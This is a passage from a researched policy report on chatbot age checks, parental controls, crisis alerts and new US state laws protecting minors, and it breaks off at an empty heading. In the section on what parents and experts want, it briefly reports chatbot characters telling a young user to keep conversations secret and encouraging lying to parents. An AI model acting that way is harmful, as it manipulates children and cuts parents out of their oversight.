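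Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and the gaps between demographic groups had fallen among the newest age-estimation algorithms by May 2026. With a cut-off age of 25, the lowest share of minors that any algorithm let through was 1.7%.

Results in ordinary use may be worse, because immigration offices take posed photographs in good light. The same Yoti algorithm's average error rose from 3.3 to 4.3 years on webcam pictures from border crossings, and a selfie in a dim bedroom is probably more like those. But a service can ask for a second selfie if the first is poor. NIST did not test the effect of a second selfie, make-up or disguise.

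### Where to set the cut-off

A service that wants to admit only adults can set its cut-off above 18. Suppose an algorithm's age estimates are right on average and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 years. A 17-year-old passes a cut-off of 18 if the algorithm overestimates her age by at least one year, or a third of a standard deviation, which happens about 37% of the time. The other figures in the table come from the same calculation.

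| Cut-off | 14-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 19-year-olds stopped | 25-year-olds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9% | 37% | 37% | 1% |
| 21 | 1% | 9% | 75% | 9% |
| 25 | Almost none | 0.4% | 98% | 50% |

Raising the cut-off for estimated age from 18 to 21 keeps out three-quarters of the 17-year-olds who would have passed, but it also sends three-quarters of 19-year-olds to another check. A more accurate algorithm would send even more 19-year-olds to that check, because their real age is below 21.

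These numbers are only illustrative, and they probably overstate the software's accuracy. Errors with a standard deviation of 3 years average about 2.4 years, close to the average for the best algorithms. But in the example, 0.4% of 17-year-olds pass a cut-off of 25, while the best algorithm in NIST's August 2025 update let through almost five times as many. Real algorithms seem to make more large mistakes than a bell curve would predict.

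NIST's results show the same trade-off. For one algorithm from the French company Idemia, raising the cut-off age from 22 to 31 reduced the share of 13- to 17-year-olds who passed from 2.4% to almost nothing, but increased the share of adults sent to another check from 7.3% to 25%. NIST gave equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, so a chatbot with mostly young users would send a larger share of its adults to another check.

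The right cut-off depends on how burdensome the next check is and what a minor could access by passing. A high cut-off is easier to defend for a romantic chatbot that lets the adults it stops prove their age in a minute than for a homework assistant that requires a passport.

### Inferring age from behaviour

OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how use changes over time, and the age the user gave. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics that users discuss.

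If the model estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT moves the account to a restricted version called ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI says it also uses this version when it is unsure of a user's age or lacks information. The account stays active, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult can then send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, a verification company. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT lifts the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

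Character.AI announced its own system for estimating users' ages in October 2025, along with its ban on open-ended chat for minors. The system uses the types of characters that users choose, together with other data from the site and from third parties, according to Briefly's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. A user who disputes the result can take a selfie, and Persona asks for an identity document only if that fails (PiunikaWeb, 2025). That November, the checks seemed limited to the United States, because users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand had seen none. If so, the ban elsewhere may have depended on the ages that users had typed in.

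The best available error figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026. At one point, OpenAI's system had classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. That would be about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. The 12% may be out of date, since OpenAI says it keeps refining the model.

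TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were wrongly put in teen mode and worried that getting out of it would invade their privacy. Even a low error rate would affect many adults. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them are adults and the system wrongly classes 5% of those adults as minors, 45 million adults would be in the teen version. If it also correctly identifies 88% of 100 million teenagers, about a third of the people in the teen version would be adults. OpenAI could reduce that share by requiring stronger evidence before it restricts an account, but more teenagers would then keep the adult version.

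In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, reported in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that the system had not moved any of its test accounts to the teen version. Testers used the accounts, which were registered to adults, for many days. The accounts did not move even after the testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

This result is troubling because a stated age is about the plainest signal a user can give. The system may still detect some minors. The testers were presumably adults working through a list of prompts, and their accounts may not have looked like a teenager's in other ways, such as when they were active. A real 13-year-old with months of history might be easier to detect, but she would have been using the adult version during those months.

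Shared devices cause another kind of error. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that a child who uses a family computer may inherit the profile of an adult who used it before. The system would then wrongly classify the child as an adult, with high confidence, and the company might relax other safeguards as a result.

Combining methods does not always make it harder for minors to get the adult version. OpenAI and Character.AI ask for a selfie only after their software has flagged an account or the user disputes its age category, so most adults never have to take one, but neither do minors whom the software misses. Suppose that the software misses 12% of 17-year-olds and that the selfie check wrongly passes 9% of the rest. If every flagged teenager appealed, about 20% of 17-year-olds would get the adult version (12% + 88% × 9%). Few may appeal, so the figure could be much closer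 to 12%.

### Identity documents and cryptographic proofs

To check a document, Persona asks for a photo of a passport, driving licence or other government ID. It reads the date of birth and compares the photo on the document with a live selfie. Users may cover the document's number. OpenAI says that it receives only a date of birth or an age prediction, never the document, and that Persona deletes uploads within seven days.

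Documents are much better than faces for telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, because they state a birthday. Mistakes are more likely to come from forged or borrowed documents, unreadable photos and failed face matches. The larger problem is that some adults have no suitable document. If OpenAI's software classifies an adult as a minor and they can't pass Persona's checks, they stay in the teen version of ChatGPT, which still allows most ordinary uses. An adult who is stuck in the teen version of Character.AI loses open-ended chat.

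A cryptographic proof of age lets someone show that they are an adult without handing over the document. It works in three steps:

1. An organisation that already knows the person's age, such as a government or a bank, puts a digitally signed record of it in an app on their phone.

2. A chatbot service asks the app whether the person is at least 18.

3. The app sends back a mathematical proof that it holds a genuine record for someone of that age. The service can check the proof but learns nothing else, not even the date of birth.

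A zero-knowledge proof can show a service that a user is over a certain age without revealing anything else about them. A well-designed proof is different each time, so two services cannot compare proofs to tell that they have the same user. The European Commission published a blueprint for an age verification app in July 2025. OpenAI's help page mentions only selfies and identity documents as ways to verify age.

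A proof of age is accurate if the record behind it is correct. It can still fail if someone else is using the record owner's phone, unless the app checks who is using it. A missing proof reveals very little, because the service can't distinguish a 40-year-old who never installed the app from a 14-year-old. A company has to either treat everyone without a proof as a minor, which would restrict many adults, or use another method.

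### The age signal from a phone or computer

California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 takes a different approach. Instead of making every app work out a user's age, it makes the operating system pass on an age that someone entered when setting up the device. The Act has these steps:

1. The account holder enters the age of the person who will use the device. This can be a parent, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*.

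2. When someone downloads and launches an app, its developer must request an age signal.

3. The operating system replies with one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the Act requires operating systems, not app stores, to collect ages and send signals, although the Act accounts for the possibility that some stores can provide a signal too.

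The operating system may send only the minimum information necessary and may not share the signal for other purposes. Under *AB 1043*, the bill that created the Act, a developer that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range wherever she uses the service. If a 14-year-old's phone has identified her as 13 to 15, the company can't treat her as an adult when she logs in on a laptop. But someone who only uses a chatbot in a browser might never trigger a request for a signal.

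The Act doesn't require anyone to verify the age, so the signal is only as accurate as the age entered when the device was set up. A mother who enters her son's real age once can have it passed to every app he installs, so she doesn't have to find each app's settings. A teenager who sets up his own phone can enter any age, and a family tablet has one age for several people. Someone placed in the wrong age range would presumably have to correct the age on the device, because the app's developer didn't choose it.

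The Act partly guards against false ages by barring developers from wilfully disregarding "clear and convincing" internal information that a user's age differs from the signal. It isn't obvious what would qualify. A single message from a user who claims to be 13 could be a joke, but months of conversations about eighth-grade teachers would be hard to dismiss. The rule could also encourage companies to analyse conversations less, so that they have less information to disregard.

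### Privacy and access

The main privacy objection to age checks is that a company can't identify minors without also checking adults. Supporters reply that a check need not reveal or store much. The chat service Discord tells users that facial age estimation happens entirely on their device, that its vendors delete identity documents, and that Discord receives only an age signal.

These promises are valuable, but users usually can't check them. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that an attack on a customer service contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. Selfies that never leave the phone avoid that risk, as do cryptographic proofs.

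Inferring age from behaviour doesn't require a document, but it may be more intrusive. OpenAI's system considers what adults talk about, which on a chatbot can include their health and marriages. Users who object can verify their age with Persona instead, if their account has that option, but this means giving up a different kind of privacy. Biometric Update criticised OpenAI for describing the selfie check as fast and simple without plainly calling it biometric.

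Mistakes also affect some people more than others. A 22-year-old woman who looks young will have to prove her age more often than a man of the same age with a beard. NIST found that the accuracy of age-estimation software varies with sex and place of birth. A second check solves this only for people who can pass it. Offering several methods would be fairer, because someone without a passport could use a selfie and someone whom the software misjudges could use a document. OpenAI does this in many countries, although Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document in Italy.

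### What an age check tells parents

Parents may not know that their daughter talks to a chatbot, and an age check doesn't inform them. If OpenAI's software classifies a 15-year-old's account as a minor's, OpenAI emails her rather than her parents, so her father might notice that she is upset and not know why.

Once a company concludes that a user is a minor, it decides how the service changes for that user. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model should not call itself a friend or suggest that it has personal feelings. ChatGPT also reminds teenagers more often to take breaks, and OpenAI shows no adverts to accounts that it predicts belong to minors. Parents did not choose these rules, and OpenAI can change them without asking.

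Unlike parental settings, automatic protection can reach teenagers whose parents do not know they use a chatbot. It gives those teenagers some protection if the age check works, but neither they nor their parents receive a warning if it fails.

California's age signal gives parents slightly more influence, since a parent who sets up a phone supplies the age that apps must act on. The bill also included provisions on parental controls until the state Senate removed them in September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). Developers learn the child's age range, but the Act does not require anyone to tell the parent which apps requested it or how they used it.

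## What parental controls let parents see and do

Parents learn nothing from most age checks. Companies that involve parents at all do so through parental controls, the settings and reports that a service gives a parent for a child's account. Most of these controls work only if the family has linked the teenager's account to a parent's.

OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta do not show parents what a teenager writes. They differ in what they show instead and in how easily the teenager can end parental supervision.

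### Joining and leaving

Either a parent or a teenager can send an invitation to link their ChatGPT accounts, and the other has to accept it. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does so. Each teenager can link to only one parent, so if the parents have separated, only one of them will receive warnings about their child.

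Meta's parental controls, called supervision, cover Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, the Meta AI app and other products. Both the parent and the teenager must agree to supervision. Either can end it, and Meta then notifies the other, according to its *Remove supervision*. A teenager who ends supervision has 24 hours to reverse the decision and can't set up supervision with another parent during that time.

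Character.AI launched a weekly email to parents, called Parental Insights, in March 2025, when at least two lawsuits by parents were under way, as Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) reported. Only the teenager can start the emails, by entering a parent's address, and Futurism criticised the tool for leaving that choice to the user. To stop them, the teenager has to ask Character.AI to remove the address and the parent has to confirm the request, according to the company's safety pages as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Teen-Initiated Parental Insights Tool*. A parent can therefore keep the emails coming by not confirming. With OpenAI and Meta, a parent can propose linking accounts but can't prevent the teenager from ending the link.

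| | ChatGPT | Character.AI | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Either, and the other accepts | The teenager | Either, and the other accepts |
| Who can end it | Either | The teenager, if the parent confirms | Either |
| What the parent regularly sees | Nothing about use | Time spent and top characters | Time in some apps and up to ten topics |
| Whether the parent can read messages | No | No | No |
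| What the parent can limit | Hours and some features | Nothing through the email | Hours and kinds of conversation |
| When the company sends an alert | Serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or an account closed over violence | Not part of the email | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm |

Google and Snapchat give parents a say over whether a child can use their chatbots at all. According to JCOTS, a child under 13 can use Gemini only if a parent turns it on, and parents can turn off Snapchat's My AI. This is close to being able to allow or forbid a boyfriend. OpenAI lists no setting that turns ChatGPT off altogether, but parents can set several blocks of time when it is unavailable.

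### What parents learn

Character.AI's weekly email comes closest to telling parents what they usually know about a teenager's boyfriend. They know who he is but not what the couple say to each other. *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (Waters, 2025) describes the email as an overview that doesn't share any conversations. A father who sees the same character at the top of the email's list for six weeks can ask his child about it.

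But the email now mostly covers teenagers who no longer have open-ended chat. Since Character.AI ended that feature for minors, those who give their real age can use only videos, stories and streams, as eSafety notes. A 15-year-old who kept open-ended chat by claiming to be 19 is unlikely to invite her father to follow her use, and the emails are for users under 18 anyway. If the bankruptcy sale goes ahead on the terms the company announced, the buyer will not receive minors' accounts, so there may be no users left for the emails to cover.

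Meta gives parents a list of up to ten topics that the teenager raised with Meta AI in the past seven days, such as School, Travel or Relationships. The teenager can see the list too. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, Relationships covers couples, families, friendships, self-identity and interactions with AI. For each topic, parents see the same full list of subjects it might include, whichever one the teenager raised.

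A girl who asks how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him would therefore produce the same entry as a boy who asks how to tell his parents that he is gay. This vagueness protects the boy if his family is hostile, but it also makes the list almost useless for noticing that a teenager has become attached to a chatbot.

Very short messages, such as "hey, whatsup?", may not produce a topic for parents to see. A lot of friendly conversation consists of messages like that, so a teenager could spend an evening chatting with Meta AI for company and their parents could see fewer topics than if the teenager had asked it about photosynthesis.

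On Messenger, parents can also see which AIs a teenager has chatted with. That list should be short for now, because Meta has closed its AI characters to users under 18. Meta promises in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that parental controls will apply to the new characters when they arrive. Parents would then learn much more from the list of names than from the topics.

OpenAI shows parents the least. Its parental controls don't include reports on how long a teenager uses ChatGPT or what they discuss, and its support staff can't give parents a transcript even after an alert. If a girl talks to ChatGPT for three hours every night without raising anything that counts as dangerous, her father won't learn about it from the linked accounts.

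### What parents can limit

Parents of a linked teenager can turn off ChatGPT's voice mode, image generation and memory, among other features, and the teenager can't turn them back on while the accounts are linked. Parents can also schedule quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. Teenagers can set quiet hours for themselves too, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), and ChatGPT suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours.

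If quiet hours had been on, the girl who told a chatbot about her quarrel at two in the morning would have found ChatGPT closed. She might have gone to sleep, texted another friend or opened a different app. Most teenagers would benefit more from the sleep than from the conversation. But a teenager in a crisis would lose access to a service that might have given her a helpline number, and she couldn't write a message that might lead OpenAI to send an alert.

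The memory switch is the only setting that changes the relationship itself, because a chatbot without saved memories carries over less from earlier conversations with the user. Turning memory off may not do much at first, since in the Google DeepMind experiment memory made little difference to how quickly people felt close to the chatbot.

Most of OpenAI's settings are permissive by default. For example, OpenAI can use a teenager's conversations to improve its models unless a parent turns that setting off. The main exception is a filter, on by default, that reduces graphic content, romantic and violent role-play, and extreme beauty ideals. Some parents can turn the filter off, but ChatGPT's other protections for teenagers remain.

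Parents who supervise a teenager's account can limit time on Meta's apps and block access at night. They can also choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, under which Meta AI refuses a wider range of requests. Even without supervision, teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen Instagram's standard protections. This is a stronger design than optional supervision because teenagers can decline supervision but can't loosen the protections without going to a parent.

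None of these settings lets a parent influence how a chatbot speaks to a particular child, for example by asking it to mention the child's friends more often or to sound less like a friend. Parents can do something like this with a boyfriend who comes to dinner, but with a chatbot they have to guide the relationship through the teenager.

### Ways round the controls

Parents can link an account only if they know it exists. Many parents in the Pew survey didn't know whether their teenager used chatbots, so they are unlikely to send an invitation. The teenager must also accept it, and linking gives her little except restrictions. In practice, linking depends on what parents and teenagers work out at home. A father who pays for the phone can make linking a condition of having one, and a notice that his daughter has unlinked her account gives him a reason to raise the matter again.

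OpenAI's system also removes the controls and stops the safety alerts if it mistakes a linked teenager for an adult. OpenAI notifies both the teenager and the parent, so parents learn of this error, unlike most errors in age assurance.

A teenager can also open a second account or use another service. If a judge approves its August 2026 settlement with the states, Meta (2026) will tell parents when a teenager links a secondary account, and will count time on Facebook and Instagram together towards a two-hour daily limit. An unlinked second account is harder to detect.

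When it announced the settlement, Meta also argued that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". Meta had an interest in saying so because it wanted TikTok and YouTube to accept the same rules, but the point applies even more strongly to chatbots. Aura found children using 88 AI platforms, and parents won't set up links on all of them.

Companies have published very little about how many families use these tools. The best available evidence is Meta's report in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) that the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year. Meta gave no starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. OpenAI's help page on parental controls doesn't include the number of linked accounts.

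### Alerts about a crisis

Alerts are the only case in which a company tells parents about something a teenager said without being asked. Meta started sending them in 2026 to supervising parents in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about suicide or self-harm, and a person reviews every conversation it flags before Meta contacts the parent (Meta, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*, 2026). Meta also sends an alert when the teenager's intent is unclear.

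OpenAI's threshold for notifying parents seems higher. Trained reviewers must first identify a *serious* self-harm concern, or behaviour that may be linked to disordered eating. OpenAI also notifies parents when it closes a teenager's account over conversations about violence, but it says these notices shouldn't apply to fiction, gaming or general anger.

The alert contains a brief description of the concern and some advice, but none of the teenager's words. This protects the teenager's privacy, and it means the parent can't judge whether the alert is mistaken. If the teenager says he was joking, the parent has only his account and the company's description to go on.

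Neither company has published how often its alerts are mistaken, but even good software would make many errors. As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose that a company has one million linked teenagers and that 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are in crisis in a given week. If the software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will correctly flag 900 teenagers and wrongly flag 9,990.

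- It flags 1,000 × 90% = 900 teenagers who are in crisis.
- It flags 999,000 × 1% = 9,990 teenagers who are not.
- Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are right, which is about 8%.

The software wrongly flags only one healthy teenager in a hundred, but healthy teenagers so outnumber those in crisis that it raises eleven false alarms for every correct flag. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The result doesn't depend much on the exact rate of crises. Using OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of severe distress would raise the share of correct flags from about 8% to about 12%.

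Human reviewers can improve on this, but how much depends on their instructions. The next table adds two kinds of reviewer to the same example, again with assumed numbers. Cautious reviewers forward 99% of the true flags and half of the false ones, while strict reviewers forward 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones.

| Who decides | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right | Teenagers in crisis missed |
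|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |
| Software and cautious reviewers | 891 | 4,995 | 15% | 109 |
| Software and strict reviewers | 810 | 500 | 62% | 190 |

Meta's policy of alerting parents when in doubt resembles the cautious reviewers' approach, and OpenAI's wording resembles the strict reviewers' approach. Meta accepts that some of its alerts will be unnecessary and calls this the right starting point. That is reasonable if a false alert leads only to one awkward evening for a family. In the example, a child flagged by the cautious reviewers has about a 1 in 7 chance of being in crisis, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the alert, and most parents would want to know that.

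Some false alerts do serious harm. A father may get angry or take away the phone, and a teenager who learns that one dark remark led to a call home may keep quiet later when she is serious. Parents who receive several false alerts may also stop believing them. In a hostile home, even a true alert can put the teenager in danger.

If each of the 10,890 flagged conversations took five minutes to review, the company would need about 23 full-time reviewers for a million teenagers. Those reviewers would be strangers reading messages that the company won't show to parents.

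Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that a user of any age is about to attempt suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. Emergency referrals don't require a linked account, as parental alerts do, so they could also help teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's.

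### What parents and experts want to know

People disagree about alerts partly because they have different ideas of what is dangerous. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yaman Yu and colleagues collected 253 Character.AI conversations from 11 people aged 13 to 21. Between May and August 2025, they interviewed parents and child development specialists about eight excerpts on a range of subjects.

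The main study followed five pilot interviews and had 21 participants, eight parents and 13 experts. Each was due to read four excerpts while thinking aloud, in interviews that took two to three hours in total. They marked what seemed good or worrying, then explained where they would draw the line and what they would want the company to do.

Parents often rated a whole conversation as high risk because of a single mention of suicide or a single flirtatious exchange. Experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm, growing dependence, or several hours a day spent with the same character.

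Parents and experts also disagreed about what companies should tell parents. Many parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as crises. One wanted notice of "even … the most minor conversation", and another suggested weekly summaries with keywords and an explanation of what was wrong. Most experts wanted companies to contact parents only in a crisis and otherwise to offer the teenager a hotline or a human professional. One expert warned that no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for parents.

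The experts disagreed about what counts as a crisis. One would report any mention of suicide, as a counsellor would. Another would answer a passing mention with a hotline number and tell the parents only if it became a pattern. Parents and experts agreed that an alert should explain the context and suggest how to start a conversation with the teenager, rather than provide a raw transcript.

Yu and colleagues interviewed few people and defined "expert" broadly. They recruited through a paid research website, accepted a relevant degree as a qualification, and counted anyone who was both a parent and an expert as an expert. The interviews are better evidence of how people reason about these conversations than of how common each preference is among parents.

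Still, some arithmetic supports the experts' preference for patterns. In the earlier example, suppose the software sends an alert only if it flags the same teenager two weeks in a row, and its errors in one week are independent of its errors in the next. False alerts would fall from 9,990 to about 100, and the software would still catch 810 of the 1,000 teenagers in crisis, if their crises lasted both weeks. About 89% of the alerts would be right.

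The real gain would be smaller, because a girl who writes gloomy poetry every week would be flagged every week. An alert also can't wait if a teenager has written that she plans to kill herself tonight. Patterns are a much better guide to emotional dependence, which builds up over months and which no company's alerts currently cover. It would show up in simple data on how long a teenager spends with a chatbot, at what hours, and whether that time is growing. Character.AI's email gives parents some of this information, and OpenAI gives them none.

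Parents also noticed that in one excerpt a character told a young user not to tell anyone, and in another it encouraged lying to parents. No company seems to offer alerts about a chatbot's behaviour. Such alerts would reveal less about the teenager than alerts about her own words, and the company would be at fault for the behaviour they reported.

### Whether watching, limiting and talking help

Research on monitoring software mostly predates AI companions, and its findings are discouraging. Yu and colleagues review studies suggesting that heavy surveillance damages trust and makes it harder for teenagers to learn to manage themselves. Most of the Android safety apps that researchers examined emphasised parental control more than teenagers' self-regulation. In one study of children's reviews of such apps, 76% of the reviews gave a single star, and many complained that the app had harmed the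 child's relationship with their parents.

Children who write reviews are probably angrier than those who don't, so the 76% is weak evidence about the average family. Many of these apps are also far more intrusive than a list of ten topics. But the older research on disclosure and secrecy suggests that a control could leave parents knowing less than before if it leads a girl to delete her messages or move to an app they don't know about.

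Some evidence supports restriction. In the survey that followed students from grade 9 to grade 12, parental control directly deterred problem behaviour. A bedtime limit on ChatGPT may work the same way, since it keeps a teenager off that app late at night whether or not her parents know what she says there. It is less likely to work against a relationship she badly wants to keep, as when Garcia took her son's phone and he found it again.

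Talking with a teenager takes less effort than using parental controls and does less harm if it fails. With the Cyberbullying Research Center, Meta wrote 11 questions for parents to ask, including whether the teenager has ever asked AI something because it felt easier than asking a person. The questions come with sensible advice not to press for an answer and to look at the list of topics with the teenager instead of alone. Parents are also encouraged to ask the teenager to show them how she uses AI, which is a form of co-use.

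Researchers don't know whether any of this changes what teenagers tell their parents, and earlier research on parents' questions gives little reason to expect a lasting effect. There is hardly any evidence on parents and children using a chatbot together, and the few parents on Reddit who described doing so had young children. Studies that Yu and colleagues cite found that even tools designed for families to manage together have problems, partly because teenagers feel awkward overseeing parents who know less about technology than they do.

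The companies could find out by running randomized trials. Meta could offer its questions to a random half of the parents who set up supervision this month, then ask the teenagers in both halves six months later how much they tell their parents and how much they hide. It could test the topic list the same way, to learn whether families who see it talk more or their teenagers go elsewhere.

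## What the laws require of companies, parents and teenagers

Parents have controls on ChatGPT and Meta AI because OpenAI and Meta chose to offer them, and either company could withdraw them. Lawmakers are starting to limit that choice. Some laws ban particular features or services for minors, some require a parent's consent, some require companies to give parents tools, and some set standards for how a chatbot may behave. A ban shifts power from the company to legislators and the officials who enforce it, while a consent rule shifts power to parents, provided somebody checks that they consented.

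American states have been the most active in legislating. JCOTS counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and 16 states had passed one by the end of July. Ten of the new laws have specific provisions for minors. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* gives a lower figure of 12 states by July, probably because that count covers only consumer safety laws. California and New York have each enacted a second chatbot law since then, so the number of laws has grown, but the number of states with one may not have.

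### Bans on features and services

New York has the most detailed ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. According to New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June. With a minor, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is a human being, real or fictional, or that it is alive or has human emotions
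- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present anything as its personal opinion or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks
- flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond answering what the user wrote
- use what the user revealed about health, well-being or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session
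- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from people or avoid seeking help
- put keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety guardrails
- produce sexually explicit material

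Hochul said at the signing that minors would no longer have access to chatbots "that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". The ban covers much more. The relational chatbot in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which told a student that it cared and was always there to listen, would break several of these rules. More than half of the parents in that experiment preferred it for their own child. Parents in New York will not be able to choose it, because the statute gives them no role. They can't consent to a feature on a child's behalf, and companies don't have to give them tools or reports.

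Some harmless uses also seem to fall under the ban. A 17-year-old who asks a chatbot to play her mother so that she can rehearse an awkward conversation is asking it to pose as a real human being, and so is a class that interviews a simulated Abraham Lincoln. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

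The 12-hour rule should make it harder for a chatbot to build a shared history with a teenager, but it has no exception for safety. If a boy hints at suicide on Monday and again on Thursday, the rule bars the chatbot from using Monday's remark to interpret Thursday's. A court might decide that the rule covers only the chatbot's replies and not a separate system that watches for danger, but the text doesn't make that distinction. California's definition of memory, by contrast, excludes information that a company needs to keep a child safe.

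New York's law covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which almost certainly includes ChatGPT. Customer service bots and research or technical assistants are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. The Business Council of New York State, a lobby group, argued that the bill would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. This is an exaggeration, because a company can give minors a plainer chatbot that forgets what they tell it, though a small company might find it cheaper to turn minors away.

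The ban protects every user until the company verifies that they are an adult. The company may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. If the age check works, teenagers whose parents have never heard of the app should therefore get the same protection as everyone else.

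Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data. An earlier version would have let people sue companies and seek punitive damages. The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, criticized those provisions in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. The version Hochul signed lets parents report a chatbot on the attorney general's website, but they can't sue the company under this law.

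Other lawmakers have tried to ban minors from whole services, as the GUARD Act in Congress would. In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to a later analysis by the legislature, he feared the bill could "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for minors. He promised to work on a replacement, which became the state's second chatbot law.

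### Parental consent

Utah, Texas and Louisiana have passed laws requiring app stores to verify users' ages and block minors from downloading apps without a parent's approval, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. California's law on age signals doesn't require a parent's approval.

When parents must approve an app download, they get two of the four powers they have over a boyfriend or girlfriend: they learn that the app exists, and they can refuse it. But they have to decide before the relationship starts, when they have little to judge. The parents of the boy who talks to ChatGPT about their separation would have approved the app months earlier, for chemistry homework, and the rule would not have required anyone to ask them again. The rule would not apply if he used ChatGPT in a browser.

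OpenAI's rules already require parental consent, so a law adds something only if it makes a company or an app store check for it. Those checks can harm some teenagers, because a parent who can block any app can also block the one a frightened 15-year-old would have used to find a counsellor.

### Tools for parents

California's second statute is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. The state Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported it, DanvilleSanRamon reports. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

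The text, as published by CalMatters (2026), sets four defaults for users under 18, which only a parent can change:

- the chatbot does not carry information from earlier conversations into later ones
- it sends no push notifications
- a single session lasts no more than one hour
- the child spends no more than two hours a day with all of the company's companion chatbots together

If no parent's account is linked to the child's, the company must leave these settings unchanged. This gives teenagers a reason to link accounts, whereas on ChatGPT today linking gives them little except restrictions. In California from July 2027, a 15-year-old who wants a third hour with a character will need a parent's permission, so her parents will learn about the app when she asks. Parents may learn more this way than from a weekly list of topics.

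It also gives her a stronger reason to claim to be 19, or to go elsewhere. The two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who divides her evening among three companies' apps could have six hours. The law also sets no bedtime, so a girl can talk to a chatbot for an hour at two in the morning and stay within the limits.

Parents can loosen the defaults as well as tighten them. If a 16-year-old uses a companion to calm down, his parents can allow longer sessions and let the chatbot remember him. They can't allow it to act as his boyfriend, because parents can't waive the law's rules on how chatbots behave.

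Parents also have less power once a child turns 16. Companies must let parents switch off access for a child under 16, but for a 16- or 17-year-old they need only let parents adjust the default settings. A company may turn memory on for these older teenagers without asking a parent, if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safeguards. This fits the principle that a parent's authority should shrink as a child matures, though part of the power goes to the company rather than to the teenager.

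Companies must promote the controls to parents with reminders and tutorials. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, they must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Neither duty will much help parents who don't know their child uses the service, since the company may have no way to reach them.

The law does not require companies to tell parents how long a child uses a chatbot or what they discuss, but it preserves any right parents have under the state's privacy act to request a child's personal information. It is unclear how far that right extends to a 16-year-old's messages, so a parent who wants a transcript may have to request one to find out.

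### An alert to a parent or a crisis line

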